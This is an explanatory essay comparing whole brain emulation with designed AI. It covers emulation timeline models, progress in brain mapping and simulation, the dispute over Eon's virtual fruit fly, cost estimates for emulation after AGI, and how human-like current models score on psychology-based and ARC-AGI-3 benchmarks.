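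2. Draw a budget B for computers, between a million and a billion dollars, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a curve M(t) for the computing speed that a dollar buys in year t. Sandberg fitted the curves to historical data and had them level off eventually. Hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C.
4. Draw the year in which serious work on scanning whole brains begins, at some point in the next 30 years.
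5. Draw how long scanning takes from then, typically around a decade, and how long it takes to learn to turn scans into working models, with a much wider spread.

Emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements is met:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Taking the latest of the three dates pushes the estimate back. If the three were independent and each had an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of all three being ready by then would be one in eight. In the model, scanning and neuroscience share a starting date, so they tend to be early or late together, which reduces the delay.

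People cite two different medians for this model because Sandberg changed the computing data between versions. He also tried curves that never level off.

| Computing data and curve | Median | Middle half of dates | Hardware never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data, levelling off (version 1.2) | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% of scenarios |
| Older data, levelling off (versions 1.0 and 1.1) | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
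| Exponential growth, no levelling off | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None |

The dates cover only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. In version 1.2, it never arrives in 20% of scenarios, and including those moves the year by which it has a 50% chance of arriving from 2064 to about 2070. With the older data there is no such year, because emulation never arrives in more than half of the scenarios.

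Hanson praised the model but objected to its minimum for computing costs. In an early version, costs levelled off near that minimum by about 2040, and the largest possible budget never grew. In many scenarios, making minds in factories would therefore always cost more than making them in wombs. Hanson could believe that computing would get cheaper more slowly, but not that it would soon stop getting cheaper while still costing far more than biology.

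This is a good objection to the model's "never", but removing the floor doesn't make the predicted date for emulation any earlier. The exponential curves have no floor, and their median date is half a century later than that of the curves with one. They follow the long-run trend in computing and miss a speed-up after 2000, so their forecasts are pessimistic for the next few decades and optimistic for the distant future. Changing only the curve and the data moves the median by 56 years.

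Sandberg says the predictions should be taken with "a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses. He is least confident about neuroscience. Engineers can compare a large scanning project with other large measurement projects, but nobody will know what kind of problem interpreting the scans is until they have solved much of it. Neuroscience is therefore the one input of the three that people can't track, and it was the last to arrive in 35% of the scenarios in version 1.2 and 51% with the older data. Sandberg points out that when neuroscience comes last, emulation could come as a surprise after a long period in which the field seemed to make no progress.

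Sandberg's model of brain emulation doesn't cover designed AI, so judging which comes first requires a second forecast. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave 2061 as the even-odds year for machines that can do every task, close to Sandberg's 2064 for emulation. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers' date was 2042. Sandberg's model gives emulation only a 2.4% chance before 2040.

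### What a copier has to understand

Critics of the copying route mostly accept that it needs no theory of intelligence, but they doubt that the "local rules" are a modest requirement. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, separates scanning a brain from what it calls functionalization, working out how neurons respond to their inputs and how those responses change over time. The rules for the first few seconds are fairly well known. But over hours and days a brain learns, and the rules for learning depend on gene activity, protein production, hormones and sleep.

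These slower rules are hard to observe. The microscopes that can image individual synapses across a whole brain need the brain cut up or chemically treated, so they capture each synapse only once and can't show how it changes. A copy with slightly wrong rules might still talk sensibly. But according to the memo, its learning, moods and personality would probably change gradually, rather like those of someone who has taken a drug for years. Biologists have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades and still cannot emulate the animal faithfully, which suggests that such a map leaves out a good deal.

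Sandberg and Bostrom proposed combining automated scans of dead brains with laboratory experiments on living cells, and refining the models until they fitted the data. Eth doubts this would capture enough. Neurons compute in their branches as well as their cell bodies, they use ten or so common signalling chemicals and around 200 less common ones, and they can influence one another without a synapse. He thinks researchers would have to watch all this in a living brain with probes a few billionths of a metre in size, which nobody had built when he wrote in 2017. If he is right, copying a brain also depends on a fourth input, these probes, whose progress nobody can chart.

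Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that copying without understanding is impractical for another reason. A program that simulates a chip transistor by transistor does so much unnecessary computation that, he says, the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 video game *Pong* that way at normal speed. Practical emulators avoid this because their programmers know what the chip is for. Without unlimited computing power, anyone copying a brain would also need to know which details to leave out, and that takes some understanding of what the brain does with them.

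### The advantages that language models share

Language models get their abilities from training, and their developers can't explain most of what the finished network does. Training can therefore produce capable software without anyone understanding intelligence or neurons. This weakens the case for copying, which depended on designers needing a theory of intelligence that copiers could do without.

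Training a language model also starts from working minds, in a sense, because the model learns from what people have written. This is a much looser kind of copying, since it imitates people's output rather than the processes behind it, but it lets engineers use existing minds without scanning one. Measurable progress is no longer unique to emulation either, since developers can plot how a model's errors fall as computing power increases. That curve doesn't show when a model will match a person. Sandberg's curves have a similar limit, since they don't show when anyone will understand a scan.

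Defenders of emulation can still argue that a faithful copy of a person would have everything a person has, including whatever language models lack. Copying might therefore still be the first route to the full range of human abilities, but only if further training never gives designed AI the missing ones, which makes this a narrower claim than the original.

### Would partial knowledge arrive first?

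Brain-inspired AI is a second competitor, and in one way a more awkward one, because emulation research feeds it. Eth lists what each route needs:

| Route | Requirements, according to Eth |
|---|---|
| Designed AI without brain inspiration | Computing hardware and AI research |
| Brain-inspired AI | Computing hardware and a grasp of the brain's general principles |
| Whole brain emulation | More hardware, detailed knowledge of the brain's parts, and nanoscale probes |

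If a team building brain-inspired AI can't find out how the brain does some job, it can write its own algorithm for that job, whereas an emulation team has to reproduce what the brain does correctly. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* uses this kind of reasoning to conclude that emulation is unlikely to come before brain-like AI. Engineers have seldom needed to copy nature closely, and aeroplanes, for example, are not close copies of birds.

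Eth's own comparison exposes a gap in the argument, since it says brain-inspired AI needs more understanding of principles while emulation needs more knowledge of details. One can imagine, as the roadmap does, researchers who know every synapse but not why the whole brain works. Emulation might therefore not require the understanding that brain-inspired AI needs. If it did, brain-inspired AI would almost have to come first. Otherwise, the order depends on how easily researchers can derive principles from details. I expect a working model of even a small piece of cortex would help a great deal, because researchers could change one part at a time and see the effect, which they can rarely do in a living brain.

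This matters to Eth because he ranks the routes by safety. Following Bostrom, he considers brain-inspired AI the most dangerous of the three, since it would be as messy as a brain but lack a person's compassion, and he would like emulation to come first. Nanoscale probes would help both brain-based routes, but he thinks they would help emulation more. Because the two draw on the same research, he expects them to arrive close together, so a modest effort could change which comes first. He gives no dates or probabilities for any of the three routes.

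A workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, considered the same danger. Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote the report, which readers quote and debate in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. The participants thought brain-inspired AI was likely to come before emulation. They also estimated that if designed AI came first, the chance of a "win", meaning a good outcome for humanity, would be roughly 14%. This figure is not an estimate of how likely designed AI was to come first.

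Despite those poor odds, the group's best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation technology. The deciding reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring some kind of machine superintelligence sooner, which the participants thought would be worse. One reader doubted the premise, arguing that models of neurons bring brain-like AI about as close as transistors bring ordinary AI. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for building intelligence, and that some parts of the brain are simple enough to simulate long before the whole.

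### What AI has taken from neuroscience

If partial knowledge of the brain readily becomes AI, existing AI methods should show traces of it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) names perceptrons (early artificial neural networks), convolutional networks and transformers as the major ideas in the history of AI design, and claims that most of them drew on neuroscience.

| Method | Main origin |
|---|---|
| Artificial neurons, 1940s and 1950s | Simplified accounts of how nerve cells fire |
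| Convolutional networks, 1980s | Recordings from the visual cortex of cats |
| Learning from errors in predicted reward, 1980s | Psychology of animal learning, and engineering |
| Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate feedback for each connection | Calculus and control engineering |
| Predicting the next word | Information theory and speech recognition |
| Transformers, 2017 | Machine translation |

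The first two rows support the claim well. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular place and angle, and others that respond over a wider area. In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima used this arrangement in a network for recognising patterns, which led to convolutional networks such as AlexNet. Transformers don't fit the claim, because they came from Google rather than a university, and their central operation, "attention", is a way of computing weighted averages that only takes its name from psychology.

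AI research has also influenced neuroscience. In the 1990s, neuroscientists recognised that dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like the error signal in a reinforcement-learning algorithm that computer scientists had already published.

Neuroscience gave AI the basic idea of a network of simple units and a good design for vision, but the ingredients that turned such networks into general-purpose models came mostly from elsewhere. The borrowed ideas were also coarse. Fukushima needed only a rough description of two types of cell, not a wiring diagram. The closest thing to an AI design drawn from a connectome is a small network that researchers in Austria and the United States described in 2020. It kept a car in its lane with 19 control neurons, arranged in a pattern based on the roundworm's wiring, but nothing like it has become a standard part of large language models.

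This history supports the idea that a little knowledge of the brain can help a lot. It is much weaker evidence that detailed knowledge will, because hardly anyone has had detailed knowledge to work with.

### The 2026 dispute over emulation research

In 2026 an opponent of emulation research argued that the lack of spillover into AI so far should reassure nobody, because brain research has contributed little to AI only for want of progress, and a project that came close to emulating a human brain would change that. Such a project would have to model many kinds of cell, in many regions, over periods from milliseconds to days. Some of these tasks are far harder than others, so researchers would finish the easier ones years earlier. At each stage they would have a partial emulation, or at least the tools to make one, which AI companies could combine with ordinary training.

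The opponent therefore thinks that solving nearly all of the problem would be excellent, because an emulated person would have human values, but that solving between 5% and 95% of it would be "quite bad". Emulation researchers might hope to use machine learning to fill in the parts they can't measure. That would make matters worse, because training can easily find something that works but needn't match what the human brain does, so the result would be more capable but less human. A company called Flourish, reportedly with $500 million in funding, is already looking for such shortcuts by trying to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

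Byrnes agrees about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, but he thinks mapping connectomes could do more good than harm, because people would learn different things from different parts of the brain. He believes the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that understanding it would help people build powerful AI. But he thinks a map of a whole brain would add little to what small studies of the cortex have already measured.

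Other brain regions, such as the hypothalamus, contain distinct groups of neurons that produce innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and perhaps compassion. Byrnes estimates that there are a few thousand of these groups, and neuroscientists characterise only about ten a year. A connectome would show them which groups to study first, and Byrnes hopes the results would help engineers give AI better motives without making it more capable.

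The opponent grants that mapping alone would not produce an emulation and isn't sure whether it would help AI companies. The remaining disagreement is largely about policy, namely how much risk of faster AI is worth accepting for progress on AI safety. The two sides nearly agree on the order of arrival, since both expect that a project that reached a human emulation would have made dangerous AI possible some time before. Neither has much evidence for this beyond general reasoning about how research proceeds, but the reasoning seems sound because it only requires that some parts of the brain be easier to copy than others and that the easier parts be useful.

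### What proponents say now

Hanson has changed his mind less than most. In a conversation that AI Impacts summarises, he put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. After GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E made the news, he still guessed in *When will computers be smarter than humans* that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first, a much more cautious claim than putting AI centuries away. AISafety.info reports that as of 2024 he expected brain emulations before other forms of cheap AGI.

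The word "cheap" makes some of the evidence against Hanson's forecast irrelevant. His forecast concerns when machines can replace most human workers at lower cost, and a model that wins medals in mathematics hasn't done that. But the cost condition applies to ems too, and the 2026 memo predicts that they will cost far more than designed AI for the same work. According to the memo, basically everyone who has thought about it expects AGI to come before emulation. Hanson is an obvious exception, though few others seem to agree with him.

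Other supporters have changed their reasons for wanting emulation. The announcement for Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023) describes designed AI as likely to come first unless someone intervenes. It raises the possibility that a concerted effort could speed up emulation enough to reverse the order, but only if AGI is not very close. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report on the state of the field, writes that the speed of AI development has made him less certain of an earlier assumption. He now stresses emulation's scientific uses, such as letting researchers try some experiments on a computer before trying them on living brains. His optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s.

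Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, presents it as a hedge in case AI progress stalls. It argues that if AI companies build computing clusters that cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion and still don't have AGI, further growth will not be worth the money, and progress will have to come from new insights, quite possibly from the human brain. This is a sensible reason to fund brain research, but it doesn't give much reason to expect emulation first, because engineers who used a few insights from the brain to get AI progressing again would have built brain-inspired AI rather than an emulation.

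## How close is anyone to copying a brain?

By late 2026, nobody had emulated the brain of any animal, not even that of a worm with 300 neurons. Emulating a brain involves recording what it does while alive, mapping its structure, and running a model that reproduces both. Researchers have made a lot of progress on all three, but they are much better at mapping brains than at recording them, and a map leaves out much of what the model needs.

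### Recording, mapping and running

Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. Recordings of spikes show how cells respond to their inputs, so researchers can use them to set a model's parameters and check its predictions. Electrodes pick up single spikes, but they damage tissue and reach a few thousand cells at most. To record more cells, researchers engineer neurons to glow when calcium enters them, which happens when they spike, and film them through a microscope. The glow changes slowly and the microscope typically takes 1 to 30 pictures a second, so separate spikes blur together.

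Zanichelli and colleagues found no recording of any animal that captured over 90% of its neurons at once and could distinguish single spikes. Nobody has passed 90% even with calcium imaging, which is slower. Recordings of mammals fall much further short. The largest in mice follow about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Following all 70 million of a mouse's neurons 200 times a second would take 14 billion readings a second, and a human brain would take 17 trillion. Calcium imaging also needs light to reach the cells, and most of a mammal's brain is too deep for that.

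Mapping is easier because researchers do it after the animal's death, when nothing moves and the work can take years. They preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres (billionths of a metre) thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes (proofreading). The resulting map is called a connectome.

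The first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on zebrafish larvae has brought this down to roughly $100. That is still far too expensive for large brains. At that price, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mouse neurons are also bigger and more branched than those of a fish larva, and in an essay for Asimov Press, Max Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. He calculates that to map a whole brain for a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to fall to around $10 for a mouse and around one cent for a human.

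Two new techniques could greatly reduce the cost. PATHFINDER, a tracing program that Google released in 2025, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, according to Schons. Expansion microscopy uses a gel like the one in nappies to swell brain tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size. The synapses are then visible under ordinary light microscopes, and fluorescent dyes can show which proteins are present. Electron microscopes reveal very little of this chemistry.

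A connectome, or wiring map of the brain, shows which neurons connect but not how they behave. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate neurons in the roundworm's head and measured the signals between 23,433 pairs of them. Signals often didn't flow as the wiring map predicted, because neurons also release chemical messengers that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these messengers. A connectome also can't show how connections change with learning, because it records them at a single moment.

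To run a model, researchers give each neuron a set of equations and connect the neurons according to the map. For small animals, this takes very little computing power. Schons points out that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, over six times as many as the roundworm has. But researchers don't know the right numbers to put in the equations. Recording the neurons' activity often isn't enough to find them, because different numbers can produce the same activity, so researchers also have to switch particular neurons on and off in the living animal and see what changes.

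### From worm to human

| Animal | Neurons | Best recording | Best wiring map | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About half of all neurons | Complete, for several worms | Crawls, but can't learn |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
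| Mouse | 70 million | About a million neurons | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny samples from patients | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Every neuron, with mostly guessed wiring |

The roundworm's brain is the smallest of the five but not the easiest to record. As the worm crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into loops, so software loses track of the cells. Most of its neurons also seem to send graded signals instead of spikes, so single-spike resolution would be the wrong goal for recording those neurons.

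BAAIWorm (2024) combines a model of the worm's nervous system with a simulated body and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. Its connections have fixed strengths, so it can't learn. Another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Those networks are simulations rather than emulations, however accurate they become.

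Researchers have had a complete map of the fruit fly brain since 2024. That year, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole brain that uses the same simple equations for every neuron. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly eat, roughly matching recordings from real flies. Most of the model's neurons stayed silent during the test, so the test provides little evidence about how flies learn, court or fly. Some of this success is still surprising, given how much the model leaves out.

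In zebrafish larvae, researchers can record activity and map wiring in the same animal, a combination the fly work mostly lacks. Young zebrafish are transparent, so most of the brain is visible under a microscope. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus in Virginia recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larva while it responded to moving images and other stimuli, and then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. In 2025 they published the recordings as a test for models that predict brain activity, and they expected to finish the wiring map in 2026. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

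Mouse researchers have a similar pair of datasets for one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. They have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. An American programme aims to map about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, has built a model of 230,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex, though it had to infer most of the connections from statistics.

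In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran the largest simulation of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, about a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The simulation is good evidence that computers can handle a network of that size, but it shows almost nothing about whether anyone can copy a person. By 2025, researchers had fully proofread only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human brain tissue they had mapped in detail.

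### Eon's virtual fruit fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Andregg didn't explain what the percentage measured, and a reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour couldn't work it out.

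Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account published two days later, is much more cautious. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model, and the signals spread through the connectome. Software then reads the activity of a few "descending" neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body. Separate controllers turn that activity into movements, which change what the virtual fly senses next.

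| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Signals that trigger grooming, feeding and turning | The connectome-based brain model |
| Body and joints | NeuroMechFly, an existing model from the Swiss university EPFL |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| How strongly a neuron's activity affects speed or turning | Eon's engineers, who chose some values by hand |
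| Activity in the visual system | A separate model, which had little effect on behaviour |

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which lead to a nerve cord where roughly 15,000 other neurons help coordinate the legs. Eon used only a handful of the descending neurons and left out the nerve cord, so its brain model could in effect signal the body to walk or turn but didn't compute the leg movements. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The shortcut is reasonable for studying how a fly chooses what to do, but it means the lifelike walking in the video is not evidence of the brain model's quality.

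Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes this its main criticism. If walking and grooming are already built into the body, they can hide the brain model's mistakes, and even random signals could produce fly-like behaviour. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* supports the point. It describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically without a copy of a fly's brain, using an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies.

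An even odder animal appeared within weeks of Eon's announcement. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington had connected a roundworm's connectome to a fly's body. They used reinforcement learning to train a network that turned signals from the worm's neurons into leg movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, who leads the Janelia group, said that any random network connected to the body in this way might do the same. (*The Transmitter* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, whereas Eon describes training by imitation.)

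The worm-brained fly shows that a brain model can't be judged by whether its body walks. It is weaker evidence against the part of Eon's demonstration that depended on the fly's wiring. In that part, virtual dust activated touch-sensing neurons, and the signal travelled through mapped connections to neurons known to trigger grooming in real flies. A good test of how much the wiring matters, suggested by the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley, is to replace it with random connections and see whether the behaviour persists. Eon's account does not include this comparison.

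The critics were right to reject the word "upload". Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation includes neurons with separate compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and several interacting systems of chemical signals. Eon's fly has none of these, and it can't form long-term memories. Carboncopies says an upload should also carry a particular individual's memories and reproduce that individual's internal activity, even when it isn't performing a task. The connectome came from one fly, but nobody has shown that the model retains any of that fly's memories.

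Andregg has replied that uploading comes in degrees. By that standard, any brain model that uses a wiring map would be a partial upload, including the one Shiu published two years earlier, and "upload" would mean no more than "model". Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told *The Transmitter* that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model", the second of which seems about right.

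### Dates and costs

Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast, based on conversations with dozens of experts and on trends in the technology. His estimates for mice and people assume that researchers first copy a brain with fewer than a million neurons.

| First convincing emulation | Optimistic date | Optimistic cost | How far off he thinks this could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | Three to eight years from 2026 | About $100 million | Not given |
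| Mouse | The 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten more years, ten times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years, ten times the cost |

With these error bars, the estimated date for a human brain emulation ranges from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. All the stated error is on the late side, so the late 2040s is the earliest date in the range rather than a central estimate. Sandberg's 2014 model gave a median of 2064, within this range. The Allen Institute also expects an emulation of a fly or fish brain in three to eight years and of a human brain in a few decades, but one of its researchers co-wrote the 2025 report with Schons, so its forecast isn't independent support.

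Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. An emulation of a particular person, with that person's memories, would come later if at all. He also doubts that AI will speed up the work as much as its recent progress might suggest. Much of the work involves handling tissue, and one slow step can hold up dozens of others. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could change the timeline, although training new specialists takes years.

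The cost of emulating a human brain is especially uncertain. Schons extrapolates from today's equipment that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, more than the tens of billions he hopes the whole emulation will cost. His optimistic figure therefore depends on scanning becoming much cheaper.

### How long after AGI?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates what would happen if AGI came first. The news aggregator PulseAugur lists its author as djbinder, a user of the online forum LessWrong. Djbinder wrote it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and says the ideas are the author's own but Claude wrote most of the appendices. The estimates of staff, equipment, laboratory experiments and computer chips rely on those appendices, and djbinder describes them as rough. Claude also helped with calculations elsewhere in the memo.

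The scanning estimate starts from a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. Twenty electron microscopes would take about four years to scan it, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger:

80 × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

Djbinder puts the cost at around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy currently looks even slower. The best system for tracing neurons this way took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need 900,000 years to image a human brain. Another kind of light microscope records 56 times as fast. If engineers could make it sharp enough, 16,000 of these microscopes and between 1,000 and 2,000 laboratory workers could scan a brain in a year, for perhaps $4 billion. That estimate depends on an instrument that doesn't yet exist, and repeated staining to identify more proteins would raise the cost.

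Proofreading a whole human brain by hand would be impossible. Experts spent 3.5 hours per neuron on one sample of human cortex. At that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Djbinder assumes that AI will do it, which seems reasonable given how quickly tracing software has improved.

Learning how neurons change over time could cost as much as the scan. Researchers might grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and then destroy them at set times to measure their chemistry. The memo estimates about $100 million for a million such measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed, because nobody has tried to find the complete rules for how even one type of neuron changes.

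Running the emulation would also be expensive. A fairly detailed model that updated every synapse 10,000 times a second would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, nearly all of it for the synapses. Most cortical neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program could save most of that work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. The main limit would then be memory. Djbinder's central estimate is 20,000 H100 chips, a standard AI processor from 2022, at $2 an hour each:

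20,000 × $2 = $40,000 per hour

This figure looks somewhat low. According to the memo, the state of the synapses takes up 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing it all would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips unless programmers could compress the data. Newer chips hold up to 288 gigabytes, which would reduce the number to about 10,000 to 17,000, though each costs more to rent.

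The memo's ems are also much slower than Hanson's, which think about a thousand times faster than people. All the chips have to exchange signals after each simulated tenth of a millisecond, and calculating each step takes about 11 microseconds. Running at ten times human speed would leave only 10 microseconds per step. Djbinder therefore expects the ems to run at most about five times as fast as people. At that speed, an hour of thought would cost $8,000, or 40 times the wage of a $200-an-hour professional. Different chips or simpler models of neurons could change these estimates a lot.

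Djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so most of this work would still be unfinished when AGI arrived. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, could then design experiments and trace neurons very quickly, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and tissue to absorb chemicals. The memo allows 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on a mouse and 2 to 4 months to scan a person, for a total of 7 to 20 months. Djbinder thinks about six months is possible if almost everything works the first time, but that more than a year is more realistic.

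The stages have to happen largely in order because scanning destroys the brain. If the team later found it had failed to record an important protein, it couldn't go back and look. djbinder estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would shorten the wait by only about nine days.

Djbinder doubts that a superintelligence would find a completely different way to scan a brain, because a scan has to pick out features about 15 nanometres across throughout the brain, and the smallest details visible in the best MRI scans of living brains are thousands of times larger. But djbinder admits to not having looked hard for alternatives, and a new invention could overturn this part of the argument more easily than any other.

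The lag could also be much longer than a year. The estimate assumes that about $10 billion of equipment is available and that AI removes every obstacle except the physical ones. A system that only matched skilled people at most cognitive tasks would meet many definitions of AGI but couldn't remove those obstacles. Its makers might see little reason to pay for an emulation once they had cheaper AI.

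## How human-like are today's general-purpose models?

Today's general-purpose models are all designed AI, since nobody has copied a brain, but they learned from human writing and in some ways resemble people closely. The degree of resemblance differs between their abilities, their behaviour, their inner workings and the way they learn.

### A score based on human psychology

Psychologists have given people mental tests for over a century and found that the results cluster. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test, for example, usually does well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method, identifies these clusters, and Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges them in levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten abilities in their AGI score from this theory. Their sample tasks include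 putting a list of made-up words into alphabetical order and picking out the shape that matches a rotated one.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
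| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Few adults would have a profile like GPT-5's. It scored zero for storing memories and zero out of four for avoiding made-up facts, which is part of the memory retrieval score. There seems to be no official total for a later model, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the 2025 scores.

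Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight, because a high mark for speed can then make up for having no lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst part, and advise people to report the whole profile as well as the total. Another way to combine the ten marks x₁ to x₁₀ is to multiply them and take the tenth root:

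(x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

This formula penalizes gaps, but it gives GPT-5 a total of zero, which is no more sensible for a model that is good at mathematics. Because the total depends so much on the formula, the separate scores are a better guide.

A harder problem is whether the tests measure the same thing in machines as in people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls this an open question that decades of testing people can't answer. Repeating a list of digits is a useful test for people because those who do it well tend to do well at other tasks that need working memory. A model may repeat the digits perfectly because they are still in its input, so its score may predict little about how well it does other tasks.

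Developers also cover up models' weaknesses with workarounds, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model with no lasting memory can reread a very long record of earlier work, and one that recalls facts incorrectly can search the web. These make a model more useful but don't give it the ability a person would use.

### New games without instructions

GPT-5 also scored zero for adaptation, the skill of working out an unstated rule from feedback. A newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests this skill much more thoroughly with a set of abstract, turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

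The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve every game, though this doesn't mean that each person solved them all. The foundation's human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra achieved best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses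 long histories so that the model can build on its earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The table suggests that Astra struggled on the Standard harness mostly because it had trouble keeping track of its work. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort on the Standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is a very large improvement. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's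 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

It is debatable which score gives the fairer comparison with people. People remember what they tried a minute ago without writing it down, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to how they play. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also manage with the Standard harness. Together, the scores show that Astra can learn these games as well as people do, but that it depends on outside software for memory, which a person's brain handles by itself.

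On the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra is much less energy-efficient than people, however. Each set of games cost between $17,000 and $50,000 to run, while ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session of nine games.

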